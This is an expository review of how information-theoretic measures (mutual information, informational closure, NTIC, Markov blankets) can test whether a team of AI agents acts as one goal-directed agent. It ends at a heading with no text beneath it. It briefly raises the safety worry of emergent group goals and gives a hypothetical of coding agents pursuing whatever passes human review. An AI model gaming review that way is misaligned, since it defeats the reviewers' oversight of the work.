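# Measuring emergence and agency in multi-agent AI systems

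## What is being measured, and the information theory it needs

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that share an environment and affect one another's work. The agents are usually language models that can use tools and work through many steps without help. Researchers who study emergence in these systems look for properties that the group has but its individual members lack. Researchers who study agency look for goals and for behaviour that serves those goals. Both lines of research raise the practical question of how to tell, from a complete, ordered log of ten agents' messages and actions, whether they are better described as one agent or as ten.

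Biologists have long asked a version of this question about ant colonies, and philosophers have asked it about companies and states. It matters for AI now because large teams of agents do real work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it. The team started from a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas that an earlier team had proved.

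The safety worry is that a group like this might have a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call such a group a "super-agent" and give the actor-critic algorithm from machine learning as a small example. The actor picks whatever actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to rate them accurately. Together they pursue the reward, although neither part is maximizing it on its own.

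*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a group's new goals from its new abilities, and holds that a group's goals do not depend on how capable it is. The Fermat team had an ability that a single agent would probably have lacked, but people gave it its goal. Bad outcomes can also occur without a group goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in single agents may compound into results that nobody wanted.

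Agents that share a resource do not automatically behave as one agent, either. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users drew on a common resource, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. This result concerns performance, and a group could in principle perform badly and still be a single agent. Still, it is a reason not to assume from the start that a group is one.

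### Three things a measure may detect

People often say that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts without specifying what they mean. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) complain that such claims are mostly informal, so nobody can compare or properly dispute them. "More than the sum of its parts" could describe at least three different findings.

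One property being measured is statistical dependence between the members, which means that knowing what one agent did helps you predict what another did. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will behave similarly even if they never exchange a message, so dependence alone is weak evidence that a group acts as a unit.

Another thing measured is predictive or causal power at the level of the group. A component is one of the parts whose behaviour the log records, usually a single agent. The analyst computes a group variable, which depends on all the components together, such as their sum or average. This variable has power of its own if it helps to predict or cause what happens next in a way that the components taken one at a time do not.

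The literature uses "causal emergence" for two different claims, that something predicts an outcome and that it brings the outcome about. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) say that when their method is used on observational data, "causal" means predictive, in the sense of the economist Clive Granger. A rival tradition follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl and reserves the word for the effects of intervening to change a variable. Rosas and colleagues object that the existing method of that kind rests on assumptions that real data rarely satisfy. I think both sides have a point, but a reader who meets a "causal emergence" score has to check which sense is meant.

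The remaining finding is that the group as a whole pursues a goal, meaning that its joint behaviour is what one would expect if the group were trying to achieve something. A group can pursue a goal without showing the other two findings, and can show them without pursuing a goal. A traffic jam persists, and its current position is a good predictor of its position a minute later, but it isn't pursuing a goal. When a team has divided the work on a proof well, one helper's edits may be almost statistically independent of another's, even though the team is clearly trying to complete the proof.

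### Agency as a matter of prediction

Most methods for scoring goal pursuit take their idea of agency from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting an object's behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. You treat the object as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that being reliably and extensively predictable in this way is all it takes to really have beliefs and desires.

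The procedure also applies to groups. If we treat the Fermat team as one agent that wants a finished proof and knows whatever is in its shared database, we should expect it to work on statements that still lack a proof and leave finished ones alone. This prediction can fail. Martin reports that in early attempts at the original project, which produced the earlier proof, the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively, so treating them as one agent that wants a proof would have predicted their behavior poorly.

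A usable measure of goal pursuit needs a baseline, because the stance can be applied to anything. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that the attribution adds no predictive power, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to fit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random behaviour as the baseline and scores a system by how much better the assumed goal predicts its choices than the baseline does.

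Researchers disagree about whether such a score is objective. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the intentional stance to imply, roughly, that no observer-independent truth exists about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett, however, writes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". In his example, Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle still miss a real pattern if they never notice that many different finger movements amount to the same order for 500 shares.

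For measurement, both sides seem partly right. Once an analyst has chosen the candidate goal, the data and the baseline, the score is a fact about the system's behaviour. But another analyst may choose differently and get a different score.

Richer accounts of agency include the standard philosophical theory, which, as MacDermott and colleagues summarize it, defines agency as the capacity for intentional action and explains such action by mental states such as goals. For groups, Jørgensen and colleagues cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who require a group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both. Michael Bratman and others look for shared intentions among the members. Jørgensen and colleagues adopt the thinner, behavioural notion and do not claim that it captures everything agency involves. This notion is practical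 because an analyst can apply it without settling what goes on inside any of the agents.

### Entropy, mutual information and intervention

To compare predictions, one needs a unit. Information theory supplies the bit, the uncertainty that a fair coin flip resolves. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, and the **entropy** of a variable X is its average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

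An agent that picks among eight equally likely actions has an entropy of 3 bits, and an agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. (Some authors use natural logarithms, which give nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats.)

**Mutual information** is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. The mutual information between two agents' posts is 1 bit if they always post the same fair bit, and zero if they flip separate coins. Mutual information is never negative, and it is the same in both directions, so we cannot use it to tell which agent influences which.

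A chess example in Dennett's lecture shows why this unit also suits goals. In a typical position, many moves are legal but only a few are worth considering. Suppose 32 moves are legal and equally likely, and the assumption "my opponent wants to win" narrows them to four. Uncertainty falls from 5 bits to 2, so the assumption provides 3 bits of information, provided the opponent does play one of the four.

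**Time-delayed mutual information** is the mutual information between a system's present state and its state ℓ steps later, I(X_t; X_{t+ℓ}). If an agent strictly alternates between posting 0 and 1, this value is 1 bit at a delay of one step, because each post determines the next even though the two always differ.

One case will come up again and again: a bit that repeats its last value with probability 0.9 and flips otherwise. Over a long run it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so without any knowledge of the present, the next value has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the present value expects a repeat. Nine times in ten the repeat comes, with a surprise of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits. One time in ten the bit flips, with a surprise of −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The average is

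0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

and the present value therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the next. That may look low for a forecast that is right 90% of the time. But a blind guess is already right half the time, and the rare misses are costly. With a repeat probability of 0.99 the figure rises to 0.919 bits. Over two steps it falls to 0.320, because the bit has had two chances to flip.

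All these quantities measure association. An **intervention** is a way to find out which variables causally depend on which. The experimenter replaces the mechanism that normally produces a variable with a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In the earlier example, two agents always post the same fair bit. Their logs would look identical whether the second agent copies the first or both copy the same outside feed. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can set the first agent's post by a coin flip. The forced post carries 1 bit about the second agent's post if the second agent copies the first, and 0 bits if the second agent copies the feed.

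Interventions matter for goals too. Jørgensen and colleagues note that calling a system goal-directed makes a claim about what it would have done in other circumstances.

### Three toy pairs

Three invented pairs of agents make the measures easier to check by hand. In each pair, each agent posts a 0 or a 1 every round.

- **The parity pair.** Each agent's bits look like coin flips. But whether the two bits match follows a pattern: with probability 0.9, a round in which they match follows a match, and a round in which they differ follows a difference.
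- **The copying pair.** Both agents post the same bit, which repeats from one round to the next with probability 0.9.
- **The independent pair.** Each agent's bit repeats with probability 0.9 and ignores the other agent's.

The definitions above give these values, in bits:

| Pair | One agent's bit about the other's, same round | One agent's bit about its own next bit | Both bits about both next bits |
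|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Copying | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.531 | 1.062 |

The parity pair is predictable only when both agents are watched together. Suppose the first agent posts 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the second posts 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The bits match for four rounds and then differ for two. In the next round they will differ again with probability 0.9, but which agent will post the 1 is unpredictable. A monitor that recorded either agent alone would record only noise, however long it ran. The pair is a special case of an example by Rosas and colleagues, in which any number of components preserve their joint parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) with some fixed probability. Information that several sources give only when taken together is called synergy.

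In the copying pair, dependence between the agents is as high as it can be, but the second agent's log adds no information to the first's. The independent pair has the largest figure in the table, 1.062 bits (twice 0.531), even though its agents are unrelated. Being able to predict a pair as a whole is therefore not evidence that its agents form a group.

These numbers don't show whether a pair has a goal. So far, saying that the parity pair wants to keep its pattern going only restates the rule, much as saying that the lectern wants to stay put restates the fact that it stays. An intervention could test whether the claim predicts anything more. Suppose the experimenter forces the first agent's bit in a round when the two were due to match. If the second agent changes its own bit to restore the match, and keeps restoring the pattern under other kinds of interference, then the claim has begun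 to predict behavior that the log alone did not.

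## Choosing the parts, the group variable and the time step

The toy pairs had predefined agents, bits and rounds. A real log of a team of language-model agents contains messages, tool calls, file edits and pauses of uneven length, which an analyst must turn into a table of values before computing any score. Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory does not determine which parts, target or timescale to use, and that a claim about emergence holds only for those choices. They advise analysts to make these choices on theoretical grounds and to report at least one alternative to each.

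### Components, records, bins and time steps

If the question is whether ten agents are one agent or ten, the natural component is the individual agent. This works less well when agents come and go. A system may shut down one proof-checker and start another with the same instructions, so the role of checker has a longer history than any agent that fills it. A single model call (one request to the model and its reply) is a smaller unit that suits systems whose agents keep no memory between calls. However, using calls increases the number of components, and a call that happens only once has no history from which to estimate anything.

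The choice of components affects what counts as a property of the group. Take four agents that form two separate parity pairs. If the agents are the components, none of them carries any information about its own next bit, and all 1.062 bits of predictability (twice 0.531) belong to combinations of agents. If the pairs are the components, each pair's current state carries 0.531 bits of information about its next state, and the larger group adds nothing. Both descriptions are correct. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to computer science, McKenzie (2025) regards it as a key insight to find an intermediate scale, such as the pairs in this example, at which new units interact only weakly.

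An analyst also has to decide what to record about each component. Actions, such as which file an agent edited, are closely tied to outcomes and often have few possible values. Numerical guesses are even easier to analyze, because we can add them up. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten language-model agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Messages capture more of the communication between agents, but long messages rarely repeat word for word, so counting how often each one occurs doesn't help. An analyst can instead use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The result then also depends on the embedding model, which may give similar lists to two messages that differ only by a "not".

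Analysts often sort values into a few bins, since the amount of data needed for a reliable estimate grows with the number of possible values. But binning can erase the effect. In the parity pair, the sum of the two bits gives 0.531 bits of information about its own next value, the same as the parity does. If an analyst records only whether any agent posted a 1, sums of 1 and 2 fall into the same bin and the figure drops to 0.048 bits. This happens because that bin mixes rounds in which the agents match with rounds in which they differ, and whether they match is the only thing that helps predict the next round.

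Too long a time step can hide a pattern. An analyst who reads the parity pair's log only every tenth round finds 0.008 bits and will probably conclude that there is nothing to find. Too short a step creates predictability that isn't there. If an agent flips a fair coin every ten minutes and posts the result, and the analyst samples its latest post every minute, nine in ten samples repeat because the agent hasn't acted, and half of the rest repeat by chance. The record therefore repeats with probability 0.95 and seems to carry 0.714 bits about its next value, although each post is random.

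Counting turns instead of minutes removes this artefact but also hides real delays. A sensible starting point is the time an agent needs to read another agent's message and respond. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to state the delay as a number and show how the result changes with it.

### Criteria for a good group variable

A coarse-graining is a rule that lumps many detailed states of a system into fewer group-level states, and each such rule defines a group variable. Sometimes the task suggests one, as in the number-guessing experiment, where it was the group's error, the gap between the agents' total and the target. The researchers also tried the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the agents' values that varies most. The error is easier to interpret, but using the principal component doesn't require assuming what the group is trying to do.

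One formal test asks whether the group variable's own past is enough to predict it. Write X for the full record of the components and Z for the group variable. Z is *informationally closed* if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

In other words, someone who has watched only the group variable can forecast it as well as someone who has watched every agent. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, measure how far a variable falls short of this, using a quantity known as transfer entropy:

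T(X→Z) = H(Z now | past of Z) − H(Z now | past of Z and of X)

Barnett and Seth call Z *dynamically independent* when T is zero. In a galaxy, for example, Newton's laws let us predict the average position and total momentum of the stars perfectly from the current values of those two quantities, without tracking single stars. An arbitrary coarse-graining of the stars' states would almost certainly not be predictable from its own values in this way. Barnett and Seth also let the analyst condition on the past of the environment, which matters for AI agents that all react to the same stream of user requests.

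In the independent pair, for example, the parity changes only if exactly one agent changes its bit, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The parity therefore repeats with probability 0.82, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty, so its self-prediction is 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

The sum takes a little more work. It is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. From a sum of 1, the next sum is 1 with probability 0.82 and 0 or 2 with probability 0.09 each, an uncertainty of 0.860 bits. From a sum of 0, the next sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, which makes 0.758 bits, and a sum of 2 is the mirror image. The average uncertainty is

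0.5 × 0.860 + 0.5 × 0.758 = 0.809 bits

and the self-prediction is 1.5 − 0.809 = 0.691 bits.

The table compares these variables with three others, looking back one round:

| Variable in the independent pair | Its entropy | What it tells about its own next value | What both agents' bits tell about its next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| First agent's bit | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
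| Whether both posted 1 | 0.811 | 0.381 | 0.397 |
| Both bits, kept apart | 2 | 1.062 | 1.062 |

Only "whether both posted 1" fails. When the agents didn't both post 1, it helps to know whether one or neither did, and the variable doesn't record that. The loss is less than 0.02 bits, and a longer history of the variable would reduce it but not eliminate it.

Anyone who knows the sum also knows the parity, so the sum cannot score lower. Its higher score therefore does not mean that it is closer to some true group level. Dividing by entropy makes the comparison fairer, and gives 32% for the parity and 46% for the sum. As with joint predictability, passing the test does not make two unrelated agents a group. Seth made the related point to Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description does not by itself define an emergent phenomenon.

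### Closure as computation

Some worthless variables also pass the closure test. In the parity pair, the first agent's bit passes because nothing predicts it. In the copying pair, each agent's bit passes, so someone counting the variables that pass would mistake one process and its duplicate for two self-contained processes. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems by examining what a variable computes.

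Their method puts two possible pasts of a process in the same "causal state" if they lead to the same forecast of its future. These states and the transitions between them form the simplest machine that reproduces the statistics of the process. A group variable is *computationally closed* if we can get its machine by merging states of the full system's machine.

For the independent pair, the full machine has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Merging 01 with 10 gives the three-state machine of the sum, and merging 00 with 11 as well gives the two-state machine of the parity. The random bit in the parity pair has a one-state machine, so it computes nothing. The two bits in the copying pair have identical machines, so they count as one process.

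Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure for any variable that depends only on the present state of the components. The reverse does not hold, because a computationally closed variable may still leave out details that would help to predict it.

One of their applications is a simulation of refugees who move between locations. Under certain conditions, the head counts at the locations are closed, so a researcher can simulate them without simulating individuals. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of locations and hardly at all on the number of people.

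This works because it doesn't matter who is where, but in a team of AI agents it often will. If one agent checks proofs carefully and another approves everything, knowing who approved predicts the team's next step better than knowing the number of approvals. Missing data is also a problem, because Rosas and colleagues say that closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the record covers the full system. A log that omits the agents' private reasoning doesn't meet that condition.

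Real systems may have no perfectly closed group variable. In that case, Barnett and Seth look for the variable that depends least on the details at each level of coarseness. They suggest that a dependence could count as small if it is statistically insignificant. That standard is risky with short logs, where even a large dependence can fail to reach significance.

### Learning a group variable from data

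*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) already proposed searching for a group variable automatically, by trying candidate functions and keeping the one that depends least on the detailed variables. Barnett and Seth did this for linear systems, with weighted sums as the candidates.

They tested the search on a simulated system of nine variables, built so that perfectly independent group variables existed only with two or six dimensions. For each number of dimensions from one to eight, they ran 100 searches from random starting points. Each search made small random changes to the weights and kept those that did not increase the dependence. With six dimensions, many searches found a perfectly independent group variable, while others got stuck on a less independent one. Searching every number of dimensions for a system of about 20 variables took up to a day on a workstation,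 and a faster preliminary search made it possible to handle systems of about 100 variables.

According to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), researchers had until then applied dynamical independence only to linear systems, and a team of language-model agents is unlikely to be linear. Other methods have different objectives. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) fits a separate dynamical model to the group-level variable. Riedl and Rosas mention recent work that learns the variable by maximizing Ψ, a score that compares how well the group variable predicts its own future with how well the members, taken one at a time, predict that future.

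A trivial variable can optimize each objective. A variable that never changes has zero dependence on the details, and one that keeps every detail has the most bits of information about its own future. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) therefore tell analysts to fix the allowed coarse-grainings and the constraints before optimizing, for example by setting the number of group-level states. They add that several candidates may tie for best, and that even the best may not improve on the detailed description.

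There are so many possible group variables that searching through them is likely to produce false positives. Two agents that each post one bit have four joint states, which we can group in 15 ways. With three agents there are 4,140 ways, and with four there are more than ten billion. If an analyst tries 100 group variables on data with no group effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the analyst reports only the strongest result, readers can't tell it from a real effect.

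Analysts usually guard against this by choosing the variable on some runs of the system and scoring it on others. Each run should fall entirely on one side of the split, because neighbouring rounds of a run resemble each other. If there are no spare runs, the analyst can repeat the entire search on data from which the effect has been removed, to see how well the best variable scores by chance. Rescoring only the variable chosen in the original search on such data would make it look better than it is.

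### Whether the answer depends on the observer

So far the choices have concerned predictability. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency also depends on choices of this kind. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to serve them. They argue that anyone applying these conditions must first make a commitment for each one, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

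The boundary between a system and its surroundings can depend on the activity. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A team's shared database can similarly count as part of the team or as part of its surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model, so two plausible sets of variables may lead to different conclusions about whether an agent is present.

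Goals raise the same problem as Dennett's lectern, because we can describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees. If every outcome has zero reward, any behaviour is optimal, so the observer has to supply a principle that rules out empty goals. Whether a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive depends on whether the observer counts any change of output as adaptation or only a change of the rule.

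Abel and colleagues make a good case that a verdict about agency needs a frame. Their further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is less convincing, because they offer no formal proof and themselves suggest that frames could be selected by their predictive or explanatory power. A defender of measurement can also reply with Dennett's point that some descriptions predict better than others no matter who uses them. For example, tracking the parity pair's parity gives better predictions than watching one agent.

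Liu and Zhang similarly hold that whether a system shows emergence depends on the coarse-graining and the property of interest, but is not a matter of taste once the analyst has fixed these and the constraints. They illustrate this by reducing two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each. Three measures of cohesion rose in one network and fell in the other, so the difference came from the networks and not from the degree of reduction.

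Still, we can use predictive success to rank frames only after choosing what they should predict, so it can't identify a single best frame. Some people want to predict parity, for example, while others want to predict sums. Liu and Zhang conclude that no view of a system is best independently of the property and constraints chosen.

Many of the resulting disagreements are harmless. Two analysts may report 0.320 and 0.691 bits for the independent pair, but the results don't conflict if one analyst states that the group variable is parity and the other states that it is the sum. Switching between bits and nats only changes the units, and relabelling the agents' posts one-to-one leaves transfer entropy unchanged.

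The problem is more serious when a different choice reverses the conclusion. Sometimes a fuller log can show which conclusion is right, as it does for the analyst who sampled the parity pair every tenth round and wrongly concluded that there was no pattern. Other cases need new data. Suppose that a human reviewer rejects half of the changes that a team of coding agents submits. The group seems to pursue working software if we count the reviewer as part of it, but the agents alone may seem to pursue whatever gets past review. Both descriptions could fit the log equally well, and an analyst who then publishes only one has chosen the team's goal without support from the log. Letting the agents work for a week without the reviewer could show which description predicts their behavior better.

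## Finding where a candidate agent begins and ends

In the coding team example, the analyst had to decide by hand whether the human reviewer belonged to the group. Analysts often take a group's members from a configuration file, which lists the agents that somebody meant to work together. But agents from two companies could start coordinating without anyone planning it, and ten agents on one list could ignore each other. It would therefore help to find the group's boundary from how the agents behave.

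Biologists have the same problem deciding where an individual begins and ends in ant colonies, microbial mats and viruses. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a grouping that carries information from its own past into its future, whether or not it has a membrane or reproduces. By this definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain smaller individuals, as a body contains cells.

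### What the system keeps and what its surroundings supply

The test starts from a provisional split of the components into a system S and an environment E. With S′ for the system's next state, Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

- **Organismal individuality**, A* = I(S′;S), is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state. It includes any information that the environment's state would also have given.
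- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(S′;S|E), is the information that the system's state still gives once we know the environment's state. Conditioning on E removes the overlap, but adds any information that only the two states together provide.
- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(S′;E|S), is the information that the environment's state adds once we know the system's state. The letters stand for "not closed". When nC is zero, the system is informationally closed: the environment may still affect it, but the system's own state already predicts the effect.

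These measures were tested on two simulated binary units, one as the system and the other as its environment. When the environment had a memory and strongly influenced the system, A* was high but A and nC were low, because the system's state already reflected the environment's. When the next state depended mainly on the combination of the two units, A* largely disappeared and A rose.

### Non-trivial informational closure

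An agent that ignores everyone is closed in a trivial way. The more interesting case is an agent whose surroundings do carry information about its future, but only information that its own state already contains. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, derive a score for this by splitting the total information about S′ in two ways:

I(S′;S,E) = A* + nC = A + I(S′;E)

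The first split credits the system with as much as possible, and the second does the same for the environment. Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) is the environment's information about the system's future minus the part that is new to the system:

NTIC = I(S′;E) − nC = A* − A

In partial information decomposition, which splits joint information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, this equals redundancy minus synergy.

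In the table, the first agent of each toy pair is the system and the second is the environment. The table adds a "comparing" pair, in which the second agent flips a fair coin each round and the first agent posts 1 if the two previous posts differed and 0 if they matched.

| Pair | A* | A | nC | I(S′;E) | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Independent | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
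| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The comparing pair shows an error in the 2014 paper. Synergy makes NTIC negative under the paper's own formula, yet the paper says that NTIC should be high when individual and environment have complex synergistic relationships. A score of zero is also ambiguous. The independent agents score zero and are unrelated, the parity agents score zero but are predictable only together, and a third system could score zero because its redundancy and synergy cancel out.

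### Tetrahymena cells and the robot ALTER3

This ambiguity affects the best-known recent use of NTIC. *Community First Theory* (Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi, 2026) tracked 105 cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled swimmer, in seven small communities that each grew from one founder. The system was one cell's kinetic energy, and the environment was the average kinetic energy of the other cells in its chamber.

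They classified the cells by comparing them with shuffled data. A cell was "coupled" if both its dependence on the other cells and its NTIC were significantly high, "information-closed" if only the dependence was, and "independent" if neither was. Early in the cells' lives, 97% were coupled. In the middle phase, 38% were coupled, 27% information-closed and 28% independent, and shortly before the next division 75% were coupled. Information-closed cells in the middle phase also moved less like their parents than coupled cells did (p = 0.041 after correction, although a test across all three classes gave p = 0.051).

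Ikegami and colleagues conclude that agency moves from the collective to the single cell when NTIC is near zero. I don't think the data can support this. A cell counts as information-closed because its NTIC failed a significance test, which could also happen if the effect was real but too small to detect. Each cell's next state was also mostly predictable from its own state all along. In the middle phase, a cell's own state gave 0.940 bits about its next state on average, while the state of the other cells gave 0.050.

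The word "closed" is also misleading here. Since nC = I(S′;E) − NTIC, a lower NTIC means that more of the information from the other cells is new to the cell, so the cell is less closed by the older definition. Ikegami and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from that definition. They argue that a cell can meet it simply by being isolated, and they are looking for autonomy within a community.

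Two months earlier, Ikegami had interpreted the same result the opposite way in the slides *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, arguing that predictive responsibility shifts from the individual cells to the collective as NTIC approaches zero. Ikegami also applied this interpretation to ALTER3, a humanoid robot run by about 20 software modules, many of which use language models. According to the slides, the modules move toward an NTIC of zero when a person is present, which marks the emergence of collective agency.

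The text of the slides contains no NTIC values for the robot. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 hours in which ALTER3 talked with visitors at the Venice Architecture Biennale. It plots when each module was active and quotes from the robot's running autobiography, but reports no NTIC or other information measure, so for now the claim about ALTER3 is an assertion. Even with NTIC values, the claim would need a control, because visitors' speech enters a memory that several modules read, and this shared input could change how the modules depend on one another. One control would be to play recorded speech to the robot, which would supply similar input without a conversation partner.

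### Searching the possible groups

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by enlarging the system one component at a time and checking whether its individuality rises and its environmental determination falls. But they show that neither of their individuality measures, A* and A, can fall as the system grows, so the search favours the largest group unless the analyst adds a penalty for size.

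Suppose agents 1 and 2 are a parity pair, agents 3 and 4 are a copying pair, and the two pairs are unrelated. The table gives four scores for each of the 15 possible groups. For the last column, we split the group into the two parts whose A* scores have the largest sum, and subtract that sum from the group's A*.

| Group | A* | A* minus 0.2 per agent | A* as share of entropy | A* minus best split |
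|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 alone | 0 | −0.200 | 0% | – |
| 3 or 4 alone | 0.531 | 0.331 | 53% | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0.531 | 0.131 | 27% | 0.531 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.531 | 0.131 | 53% | −0.531 |
| One from each pair (4 groups) | 0.531 | 0.131 | 27% | 0 |
| 1, 2 and one of 3 or 4 (2 groups) | 1.062 | 0.462 | 35% | 0 |
| 3, 4 and one of 1 or 2 (2 groups) | 0.531 | −0.069 | 27% | −0.531 |
| All four | 1.062 | 0.262 | 35% | −0.531 |

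A penalty of 0.2 bits per agent selects the parity pair plus one unrelated agent. No other per-agent penalty would rank the parity pair first, because agent 3 alone predicts just as much and incurs half the penalty. Adding one agent at a time doesn't identify the pair either. If the analyst starts with agent 1, adding any of the other three agents raises A* by 0.531, so the increase doesn't distinguish agent 1's partner from the other two.

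*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) uses a stricter rule for groups of species. An individual must predict its future better than any of its parts does, and any addition must make the prediction worse. Applied to the share of entropy, this rule rejects the parity pair because adding agent 3 raises the share from 27% to 35%. Only the measure in the last column singles out the parity pair. It gives the copying pair a negative score because it counts the same prediction twice.

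The number of groups grows quickly. As *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) points out, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n components into a system and an environment. That makes 14 for four agents (the table adds the whole team), 1,022 for ten, and about 10³⁰¹ for a team of 1,000 like the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. If the analyst wants to divide the entire team into groups, the number of ways B(n) follows from

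B(n+1) = Σₖ C(n,k) B(k), with B(0) = 1 and k running from 0 to n

Here k is the number of agents outside the newest agent's group, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose them. The formula gives 5 ways to divide three agents into groups, 15 for four agents and 115,975 for ten. A practical shortcut is to test only groups whose members exchange messages, but this can miss groups that coordinate in some other way.

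### Markov blankets

A rival test looks for separation instead of self-prediction. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a group off from everything else. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

The term "Markov blanket" comes from Pearl's work on networks of variables, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used the idea to mark off living things from their surroundings. The blanket might be a biological cell's membrane or the messages that go in and out of an AI agent.

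The usual objection to the Markov blanket test is that blankets are almost everywhere. Suppose that ten agents communicate only through a shared database, and that each agent's next reply depends only on the database's contents and its own random sampling. Given the contents, the replies are independent of one another. The database is then a blanket for each of the 1,022 groups that contain some but not all of the agents. The test therefore shows how the agents communicate, but not which of them belong together.

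One response is to make the blanket test stricter. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes a version based on disturbances in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule. A region is autonomous if disturbances inside it reach some later region in full, while disturbances in a thin collar around it barely reach that later region. This test can also fail to single out any region. Under a rule that sets each cell to the parity of its four neighbours, every region of a given shape gets the same result.

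Doubrovinski suggests that the test would become selective if the system had a boundary that repairs itself. An experimenter could look for such repair in a team of AI agents by closing the channel its members use and seeing whether they open another.

### Intervening on both sides of the boundary

A log of the copying pair can't show whether the first agent repeats its own last post or the second agent's. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, address this with effective information (EI), the mutual information between present and next state when the present is set at random. They set the system and the environment independently, with all states equally likely, and define the system's flexibility as

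EI(S,E → S′) − EI(S → S′) − EI(E → S′)

If the first agent in the copying pair repeats itself, its current post carries 0.531 bits about its next post, and the other agent's current post carries none. If it repeats the other agent, the figures swap. Flexibility is zero in both cases. In the comparing pair, neither current post is informative alone, but together they determine the next post, so flexibility is 1 bit.

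Yang and colleagues computed flexibility for all 256 elementary cellular automata and found that it tended to be higher in those with more complex behaviour. Unlike ordinary mutual information, flexibility didn't depend on the starting state. In models of gene regulation, feedback loops had the highest flexibility of the three-gene patterns they compared.

They interpret flexibility as the ability to respond to a changing environment. Someone looking for a boundary could instead interpret the 1 bit in the comparing pair as a sign that the boundary cuts through a single mechanism. The number is compatible with both interpretations. Random settings are also hard to apply to language models, since most random strings are nonsense that no agent would send. An experimenter would have to choose a short list of realistic messages, and the score would depend on that list.

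### Identical copies

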